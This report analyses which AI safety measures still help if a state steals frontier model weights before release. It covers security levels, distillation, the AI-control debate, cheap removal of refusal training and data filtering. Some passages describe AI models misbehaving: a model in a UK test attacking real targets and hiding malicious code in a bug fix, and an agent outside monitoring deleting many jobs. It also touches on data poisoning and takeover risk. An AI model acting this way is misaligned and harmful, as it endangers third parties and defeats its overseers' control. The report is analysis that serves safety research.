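# Which AI safety investments keep their value if a state steals frontier model weights before release

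## What does a state gain by stealing an unreleased AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Part of their spending goes to safety, which includes training models to decline harmful requests, testing them for dangerous abilities, monitoring how customers use them, studying their internal workings and securing the computers that hold them. Governments also impose controls on AI chips, and other organisations prepare society for misuse. Much of this spending relies on the developer deciding who runs the model and on what terms. A foreign intelligence service that copied the model could run it without the developer's permission. Some of the spending would then offer no protection against that service, and how much would depend on what it copied and when.

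### What is in the file and what stays on the server

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Training means adjusting the weights until the output is good, which usually takes months and many thousands of chips. After that, everything the model can do by itself is in the file. A state that steals the file can run the model and alter it, provided it has suitable software and enough chips.

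Some protections are built into the weights. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests, and data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A thief who copies the weights gets both, but can strip out the refusals fairly cheaply. Other protections run on the developer's servers. Classifiers (smaller models that read requests and answers) block some of the traffic, account checks keep some people out, and staff can search the logs for patterns of misuse. The thief doesn't get these protections and has no use for them.

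Anthropic's current models show how much can depend on server-side safeguards. In its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ in how much the blocking classifiers cover. So anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

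### From training to release, or to no release

A model's weights exist well before the public can use the model. Developers first train a "base" model on vast amounts of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to help or refuse. They then train it to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and decline some requests, saving copies as they go. They test it and start using it internally, then perhaps give access to selected outsiders before releasing it to the public.

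A delay can expose a model's weights to theft only once those weights exist. Anthropic is putting off the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it meets safety standards, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and this pause gives a thief nothing to steal. The company has also created a 14-day interval before anyone may use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to a brief printed with EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). During those two weeks, the finished weights sit unused on the company's machines, where a thief could steal them.

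Caution about release can make the window much longer. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release until the Fable 5 safeguards were ready. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). There are good reasons to hold a dangerous model back, but each month of delay also adds a month in which a thief could have a model that the public does not.

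Some models may never be released, which would leave the period "before release" open-ended. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had an internal system, "Model 2", which it had no current plans to release. In mid-July this was its most capable model, though only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. The blogger thezvi (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it may be highly specialised for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release.

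Early theft means that one capable state copies the weights before the developer releases the model, perhaps without the developer noticing. The developer still has the original and may release it months later with all the usual safeguards. The state gets no later versions unless it steals them too, and the theft does not by itself give it the developer's code, staff or chips. A copy taken during internal use probably contains most of the developer's safety training, while a base model, stolen earlier, has no refusals to remove.

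No public evidence shows that a state has stolen a frontier model before its release. Such a theft is an assumption in this report, and the main reason to take it seriously is the state of AI companies' security.

### Which attackers the developers can stop

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep from its weights. The report describes these attackers by the size of the operation they could mount.

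| Level | Attacker the developer should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
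| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A state attacker at SL4 has more money than an attacker at SL3, and it can also intercept communications, give its operatives legal cover, plant or recruit staff, and get physical access to buildings. At SL5, it also has techniques years ahead of anything public.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), and Reuters could not verify the story independently. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staffer who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3, and that SL3 is itself well below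 what it takes to hold off a state like China. Closing the gap would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employee access. These measures could slow model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it.

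Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, since an outside reviewer cannot see most of the controls that matter and could misjudge them in either direction. But it concerns whether the company reaches SL3, and a capable state is an SL4 or SL5 attacker. Anthropic more or less agrees with its critics about state attackers. Its August risk report says that its current protections cover only cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report excludes sophisticated insiders and states using novel chains of "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure against these attackers, and that it is investing heavily to become so.

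"Just below" SL3 may refer partly to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, since RAND's third level covers insider threats. This is a guess, because the published accounts include no breakdown.

"Out of scope" means that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop a state from stealing the weights, but a state could still fail. One of the ten controls Anthropic lists limits how fast data can leave its systems, which works because weights are large files. Copying a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but about three months at a megabit per second, giving defenders much longer to notice. Another control requires two people to approve access to the weights. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten from the public version.

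Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing sites, and some of their operators have less mature security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. And as the company closes the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, with stricter customer checks and measures against copying, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

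### Three things a developer can lose

Reports of "stolen AI" cover at least three losses: the weights, the know-how used to make them, and abilities that a rival copies from the model's answers.

Nevo's account of what a thief gains from stealing model weights is mostly about avoided costs. The developer has already paid for the chips, gathered and cleaned the data, and worked out the algorithms, and the weights contain the finished result in one file. The thief pays for the break-in and then for running the model, a small fraction of the training cost.

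Know-how is the code, the data recipes and the record of what did and did not work. A thief who steals it still needs chips and months to produce a working model, but it keeps its value longer than stolen weights because it also helps with the next model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they did it as security testing and reached the company's private code. If a firm of that size could get to the code, a state very likely could too.

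In distillation, a rival copies a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic's working definition of a successful attack requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement on high-risk tests in areas such as coding, cyber-offence and biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the company has accused Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios have both called the practice "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation.

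The officials' word blurs the important difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights. Distillation gives a partial copy and requires querying the original, so an outsider can hardly distil a model that only the developer's staff can use. For an unreleased model, a state's serious options are to steal the weights, steal the know-how or wait.

As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, and none of the breaches reported since then was one. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them query Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. Other reports concern older espionage methods. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence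 to fight state espionage*, mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more to do so. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for staff who watch for insider threats.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A state that succeeded would want to keep quiet about it, and developers can miss things for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons were off for all of its human-feedback vendors from May 2025 to April 2026, across some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned them off also stopped the logging of flagged traffic. A wrong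 setting ought to be easier to find than an intruder who is hiding, and this one lasted eleven months. The comparison is loose, since access to weights gets closer attention than vendor traffic.

### What the state could use it for

**Cyber operations** are the clearest gain. A US official said in June 2026 that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems within hours (CNA, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, deliberately allowing internet access and removing Mythos 5's usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In one, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix and using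 a second account to approve the change, but it had picked the wrong target. A state that stole the model would therefore get its unreliability along with its hacking skill.

States can already use AI for hacking without stealing a model. Fortune (2025) reported that a group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool in attempted attacks on about 30 organisations in 2025. Anthropic identified the group, with high confidence, as Chinese and state-sponsored, and detected the activity because the attackers were working on its servers. In its threat report for December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Stealing an unreleased model would therefore give a state a better model than the ones it can already misuse, and nobody could cut off its access.

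Stealing a model before release would also give a state more time to find software flaws before defenders fix them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, so that defenders could work with its strongest model before everyone else had something similar. A state that had already stolen the model would be searching that software for the same flaws during those months.

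Anthropic argues that AI has removed much of the labour and tooling advantage that state operations had over individuals. If so, attackers with the least labour and tooling gain the most from a model, while a state that already has good hackers gains mainly in volume and speed. Cryptography may be an exception. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems, and Faisal notes that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A state that stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat it, which for a few months could be worth more than many ordinary break-ins.

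**Weapons work** is a weaker motive, at least for a state capable of the theft, which has its own scientists, laboratories and materials and probably doesn't lack advice. Anthropic argued that the classifier gap posed low risk because real help with a biological weapon takes sustained, repeated interaction over weeks, not a handful of exchanges. A state with the weights could use the model for as long as it liked, leaving no record on anyone else's servers. The larger danger is that the weights then leak to other states, criminals or the public, some of whom do lack expert advice.

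**AI research** may be worth more than either. Anthropic tests how far its models can substitute for its own researchers. Thezvi reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, so a rival laboratory would most want Model 2, which has no release date. The scores are a rough guide at best. Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

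The state could also distil the stolen model. Customers of Anthropic's newer models see a summary of the model's reasoning, partly because the full text would be better training material for anyone trying to copy the model. A state that runs the weights itself can read all the reasoning and generate as many examples as its chips allow. It could train its own models on these examples to give them the stolen model's abilities, then develop those models further. The advantage lasts only until the state's own laboratories would have developed the same abilities without the theft.

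**Economic use** is hard to keep secret. If a state sold access to the model, or let its companies build products on it, people would notice the resemblance and the developer would learn of the theft. Quiet use inside ministries and state-owned firms is more plausible, but its value drops once the developer releases the same model or a better one. Transformer makes a similar point about distillation, arguing that officials talk mainly about unfair competition when national security is the stronger reason for concern.

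Stealing the weights lets a state **study the model for weaknesses** in private. An outsider who wants to get past a model's refusals has to try prompts on the developer's servers, where each failure may trigger a flag. A state with the weights can try millions of prompts unobserved. It can also calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the model's answer, which makes the search far more efficient. If the developer later releases the same weights, the state already has a list of inputs that work. Some would get the model to help with forbidden tasks, and others would be prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that hijack a model working for someone else. The developer's server-side classifiers would still be an obstacle, because the state has no copy of them to practise on.

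If the developer never releases the model, the state's targets would be the developer's own agents. Some of Anthropic's agents have worked on computing clusters with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. Staff discovered one of them because it deleted a large number of jobs.

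## Does a theft make technical safety work pointless?

A state that has copied the weights runs them on its own chips, beyond the developer's control. Dan Braun, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has argued that this undercuts much of technical AI safety. When he raised model security with people in the field, they often agreed that it was important but said it didn't really affect their own work.

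### Braun's argument

Braun took AI control as his example. Researchers in this field look for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its developer, without letting it do damage. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model able to subvert its developer would be very capable in general, and could do great harm if nobody took precautions.
2. The best state hackers would therefore spend heavily to steal it, or to steal enough know-how to rebuild it.
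3. Today's developers can't stop a top-priority operation by such hackers, and won't be able to for several years.
4. Control consists of precautions that somebody has to operate around the model, so it does nothing on a copy whose holder doesn't operate them.

Braun concluded that control would help in the coming years only if the dangerous models didn't attract the best hackers, if only well-defended organisations built them, or if the thief took its own precautions and didn't misuse the model. He added that the research might be useful later, once developers can keep states out. Commenters pointed out that the reasoning isn't specific to control. Braun agreed, and widened his claim to any method that takes real effort to operate after training.

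States will plausibly want such models. *The Checklist*, an essay on what an AI company has to get right, predicts that the weights of economy-transforming AI will be among the world's most sought-after resources. Demand for today's models is already strong. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with their government's awareness. This is weaker evidence that a state would mount an expensive break-in, because the companies got much of what they wanted through bulk subscriptions and resellers, though those don't give access to an unreleased model.

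Whether developers can stop a state is more disputed. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and Braun's follow-up essay, *Implications of the AI security gap*, puts frontier companies at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5. RAND found that preventing theft by motivated states may be impossible without government help, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). On the other side, Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that the task is very hard but thinks weights are a good thing to concentrate on protecting. The problem needs no new fundamental science, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and is one of the more tractable in AI safety. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* adds that by the time weights are worth a top-priority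 attack, developers will have powerful AI to help defend them. (Redwood is a non-profit that works on control.)

The experts RAND consulted disagreed just as widely. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. The optimists are mostly describing what developers could do, while Braun is describing what they are likely to do in the next few years, so both may be right. Either way, if a state steals a model's weights early, later security improvements can't protect that model.

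Braun's last step is true almost by definition, but it covers only harm done with the stolen copy. To conclude that control prevents no significant harm, one has to assume that the stolen copy does far more harm than everything else.

### "Approximately nothing else matters"

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has followed AI companies' safety practices closely, comes close to that assumption. He wrote that if the leading developer can't stop critical models from leaking to actors who won't run them very carefully, "approximately nothing else matters". Safety would then have to rest on properties that such actors are unlikely to reverse. He suggests alignment (giving the model the intended goals) and perhaps unlearning (training that removes dangerous knowledge). He thinks it is much harder to build a critical model that stays safe if stolen than one that a careful developer can deploy safely.

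Several people found it an overstatement to say that a theft makes technical safety work pointless. One objected that if several problems could each cause disaster on their own, the reasoning that makes alignment work useless while security is unsolved would also make security work useless while alignment is unsolved. It would be odd to conclude that neither matters, since all of the problems have to be solved.

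Another commenter thought the main danger came from whoever first trains a dangerous model, since a thief starts behind a developer who has already been using the model for a while. This argument is much weaker for early theft, because the thief can copy the weights as soon as training ends. A third commenter expected the organisations likely to build highly capable AI to scale it up about as fast as they can anyway, so a leak to one more careless actor would change the odds less than Stein-Perlman supposes. That may be right, but it means theft adds less risk only because the developer already poses more.

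The most useful objection is that careful actors may keep most of the power, even with careless actors around, if they start with most of the world's chips and can run their models safely at little extra cost. This holds only if attacking isn't much easier than defending. If someone could use a single stolen model to start a pandemic, the careful actors' advantage in chips wouldn't protect them.

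### What the developer still has to do

One commenter on Braun's post worked through the case where China steals a model and uses it heavily. The developer can't undo that, but it still wants honest work from its own copies, for instance on computer security and safety research, and it still has to keep them from gaining power inside the company. In the commenter's scenario, the two countries then agree to slow down, and each takes enough care to stop its copies from escaping, which doesn't require China to be good at control in general. Both sides use the time to look for a cheaper and more reliable way to align models.

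The agreement seems unlikely. But the developer needs honest work from its own copies of the model whether or not China agrees to anything, so the theft does not make control useless.

Delay has some value even without an agreement. Braun himself notes in *Implications of the AI security gap* that the people who run leading state hacking agencies don't want terrorists to have a dangerous model either. They might share it with allies, but they would probably try to guard it. If it matters how many actors hold the model and who they are, stopping weaker attackers is worthwhile even when the strongest get through.

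A state that suspected its stolen model of sabotage would have good reason to contain it. Braun came to think he had underestimated how much control anyone needs to get useful work out of such a model, which ought to make thieves more careful or deter them. He didn't want to put much weight on this, and he and a commenter agreed that some holders might not see that control was in their interest. Another commenter proposed publishing control methods so that a thief could at least find them. A thief's self-interest also covers only some of the danger, because a thief wants a model that obeys it and has no use for a safeguard that stops the model from helping with its cyberattacks.

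Even if security works and no state gets the weights, Braun thinks an adversary could still cause a catastrophe by sabotage. An adversary can plant material in the training data that weakens the model's safeguards or changes its behaviour. The limits on outgoing data that protect the weights don't prevent this, and developers can't restrict incoming data nearly as tightly because training takes huge amounts of outside data. Braun expects states to be less interested in sabotage than in theft, but he thinks sabotage would be so much easier against a reasonably secure company that anyone concerned about AI going rogue should worry about it more.

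Other developers would catch up as well. Braun supposes that the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most mental work) arrives soon, at a company that no state can steal from or sabotage. He thinks other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, would very likely build their own within a year, and he suggests two years to readers who doubt this. Dangerous abilities may also reach the public through open-weight models, without any theft. As of August 2026, the industry expected these models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. To some extent, then, a theft brings forward a situation that defenders would face anyway, and preparing for it is useful either way.

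The last reply is that Braun's argument proves more than he intended: if poor security is a reason not to work on control, it is also a reason not to work on alignment. Even a perfectly aligned model is dangerous once a rival state has stolen it. The theft could quickly lead to a war fought with AI, or push the developer to build a stronger and less trustworthy model to stay ahead. This may only mean that theft lowers the value of most safety work, by different amounts, though some readers will take it as a sign that the argument is wrong. Alignment has an advantage over control here because it is in the weights, so the thief's copy is aligned too unless the thief trains that away.

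### Paying for safety when a rival has the same model

The same commenter who described the Chinese scenario restated Braun's point in terms of a safety tax, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to run its model safely. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model of this tradeoff, in which each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how it fares against the others.

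A developer can take extra time for safety work while it is ahead of its rivals. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time different levels of political will might provide. Strong international cooperation could give ten years for safety work, and determined action by the US government could give one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only the length of its lead, two to nine months. A theft that gives a rival the company's best model could eliminate most of that lead in a day.

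A theft wouldn't necessarily erase the developer's whole lead. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else about how to build one. The thief therefore catches up on one model without learning to make the next, unless they also get the developer's research secrets. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief may be able to get some of those secrets by asking the model. A thief who could reach the weights has also probably taken many of the secrets directly.

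The prospect of theft also affects how much effort developers put into safety before any theft occurs. In theory, a developer with more capability to spare should put more of its effort into safety, because each further gain in capability is worth less to it. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, this effect is weaker than one would expect, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking.

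Under this kind of pressure, safety methods that need few resources do much better than those that need many. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company with a small lead, describes what happens once the leader has found a way to align very powerful AI. Competitors will use the method if it needs few resources, but those who are racing hard will refuse it if it needs many, and a leader who keeps using it may then be overtaken. A theft puts one more competitor close behind, so the leader has fewer resources to spare for safety.

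The safety tax can stay small even if some precautions are expensive. According to *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, if a developer spends a hundred times the usual amount on checking 0.1% of a system's actions, the whole system costs about 10% more. The developer has to know which actions are critical, which will be easier for some kinds of work than for others. A theft would do the most harm when the tax is near its peak, which *Safety tax functions* expects somewhere in the middle of a technology's development, because weak systems need few precautions, while for stronger ones somebody first has to do the safety research.

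Bad security can also reduce how much American companies lose by slowing down. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models and algorithms, a slowdown by American companies would slow China too, and they would keep most of their lead. The AI2040 roadmap treats such an early slowdown as having almost no downside, provided that the American companies coordinate among themselves. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the related possibility that better security might encourage companies to race, because winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model. Both arguments assume that the rival depends on repeated theft. A state that can develop a stolen model further by itself will keep advancing when the developer slows down.

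### Three sources of harm

Much of the dispute comes from treating "harm from the model" as one quantity. After an early theft, harm has at least three sources: the developer's customers, the thief, and anyone who gets the weights through further leaks. It is useful to ask which of these sources of harm a safety investment reduces.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. Harmful customers would do 10 units of damage with it, the thief 30, and people who receive leaked copies 20. The thief's 30 includes only damage it couldn't have done with its own models. Monitoring on the developer's servers prevents 90% of the damage from customers and none of the rest. Patching the flaws before anyone exploits them halves the damage from all three groups. Assume both measures cost the same.

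| Source of harm | Harm | Monitoring prevents | Patching prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Thief | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Onward leaks | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total with a theft** | **60** | **9** | **30** |
| **Total without a theft** | **10** | **9** | **5** |

Monitoring is the better investment if no theft occurs. After a theft, monitoring still prevents the same amount of harm, so it isn't pointless, but patching prevents more than three times as much. The percentages and units are invented, and real monitoring and patching may do better or worse.

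However, some customers may switch to leaked copies. If half of the harmful ones do, only 5 units of harm remain on the developer's servers, and monitoring prevents 4.5 of them. Patching still prevents 30, because it works equally well wherever the attackers get their model. Switching would be easy if the weights became public. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with every safeguard deliberately removed.

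**If nobody detects the theft**, the harm is the same, but the developer counts only the harm involving its customers. Monitoring prevents 9 units of that harm and patching prevents 5, so the developer spends its money on monitoring. It could do better by estimating the chance, *p*, that a theft has happened. Patching then prevents 5 + 25*p* units on average, which is more than 9 once *p* exceeds 16%. With these numbers, the developer should prefer patching well before it thinks a theft is likely, rather than wait for proof.

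**If the thief guards its copy well and nothing leaks onward**, 20 units of harm disappear and harmful customers have no leaked copies to move to. Monitoring then prevents 9 units of harm and patching prevents 20. Patching keeps a smaller advantage as long as the thief itself attacks targets that the patches protect.

**If the model itself has dangerous goals**, the arithmetic changes more. The model can do harm without a malicious user, so everyone who runs it is a source of danger, including a well-meaning developer. The harm may also be a catastrophe that can happen only once, in which case adding up units of harm no longer works. Suppose the developer's copies have a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe, again an invented figure, and control cuts this to 2%. Without a theft, control lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. If a thief's copies have their own, independent 20% chance,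 control lowers the total risk from 36% to 21.6%, or 14.4 points, so it keeps most of its value. If the thief is so careless that its chance is 90%, control lowers the total by only 1.8 points, from 92% to 90.2%.

Control keeps its value in proportion to the chance that nobody else's copy causes the catastrophe first. Stein-Perlman is therefore right if the thief is almost certain to cause one, but not if the thief probably won't. Control also loses value as more actors hold the weights. With five other holders at 20% each, it reduces the total risk by about 6 percentage points instead of 18. Alignment that survives in the stolen weights is worth more after the theft than before, at least against this danger. If it cuts the chance from 20% to 2% for both the developer and a single thief, the total falls from 36% to about 4%. It wouldn't stop the thief from deliberately misusing the model.

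Nobody knows how likely a stolen model is to take over. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under his most careful plan to 75% under his least careful. These estimates are for the whole world, not for one thief, but if the risk from a very careless thief were around 75%, control work at the developer would still keep about a quarter of its value.

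## Do safeguards trained into the model survive?

How well safety training holds up in a stolen model depends on what the training changed. Some methods change how the model responds to requests but leave its knowledge intact, and someone with the weights can undo them quickly and cheaply. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so a thief who wants it has to teach it to the model.

### Undoing refusal training

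A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. If the training text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until refusals become the most likely answers. Because these adjustments depend only on the wording of the answer, they don't penalise the model for knowing virology. The model even needs some of that knowledge to recognise a dangerous question.

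The knowledge therefore stays in the weights. In 2023 Jain and colleagues described what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" on top of abilities the model still has. A customer can only search for prompts that get past the wrapper, but a thief can train the model further to make it comply, which takes little training because the abilities are still there.

Removing safety training costs very little by the standards of frontier AI. Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper that collects such results. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. It has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Today's frontier models are much bigger, but even if the cost rose in proportion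 to size, altering a model with three trillion parameters would cost less than $10,000.

Developers have tried for several years to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, several of which concern safeguards that survive tampering. It reports that adversarial fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning intended to defeat a safeguard, still undoes the best safety training within dozens of steps. (A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.) The paper covers models that anyone may download, but a thief can do everything a downloader can. A company that plans to keep its model on its own servers has less reason than one that publishes its weights to build in anything sturdier than refusals.

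### What removal does to the rest of the model

Removing the refusals mostly leaves the model's other abilities intact, which makes it more attractive. Lermen and colleagues' altered model kept its performance on two general tests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from a range of open-weight models with a single edit to the weights. They found little change on standard tests, apart from lower scores on one that measures truthfulness.

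The thief might still end up with a model it couldn't trust. In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model misbehaved well outside programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

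When Betley's team changed the training examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. The team also tested a model fine-tuned simply to accept harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the flawed-code model did, but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. So a state that only wants its copy to stop refusing can probably achieve that without much else going wrong. Training the copy to plant hidden flaws in other people's software is riskier because it is close to what Betley's team did, though describing the purpose openly in the training examples might avoid the problem.

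A thief can also remove safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users can weaken them by fine-tuning a model on harmless material, and that standard tests often miss the change. A state would probably want to adapt a stolen model to its own language, software and agencies. If it did so carelessly, it could train away any alignment the model had without noticing.

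### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering happens before the model is trained. If the developer removes the virology papers that matter for weapons, the model has no hidden knowledge from them for a thief to uncover. The filtering also affects every later copy, including the base model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons, using a public set of harmless questions on topics such as virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for the dangerous material. Their filter first searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and let through those with few or no matches, which were more than 90% of the total. A small language model then classified the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the language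 model and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text on certain topics and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about those topics but did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly defeated the safeguards added after training.

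An attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much computing in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used documents from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Those documents were fairly harmless, and assembling a set with real weapons knowledge could take much scarcer expertise.

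A model can also use information from its prompt that it never learned in training. The filtered models did well on the questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen topic, prevented this. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Answering a question about a passage is much easier than running a weapons project, so this result may make filtering look weaker than it is. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct comparison, on complex real-world tasks, between a model that knows a field and one that has to look everything up.

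Removing whole documents throws away useful text, and it can miss a few dangerous sentences in a document about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. A small classifier marked the tokens that carried the unwanted knowledge, and the model trained on the rest of each document. They didn't have the resources to train models capable of anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

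Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about 30 times less compute. The model scored near chance on medical exam questions, slightly below normal on biology, and about normal on other subjects. The compute factor grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on frontier models.

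A thief doesn't face the full 7,000-fold increase, though. The stolen model has already learned the language and much of the neighbouring science, so the thief only has to add what is missing. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much this takes, using token filtering on a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 230,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of two novels, the model predicted such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

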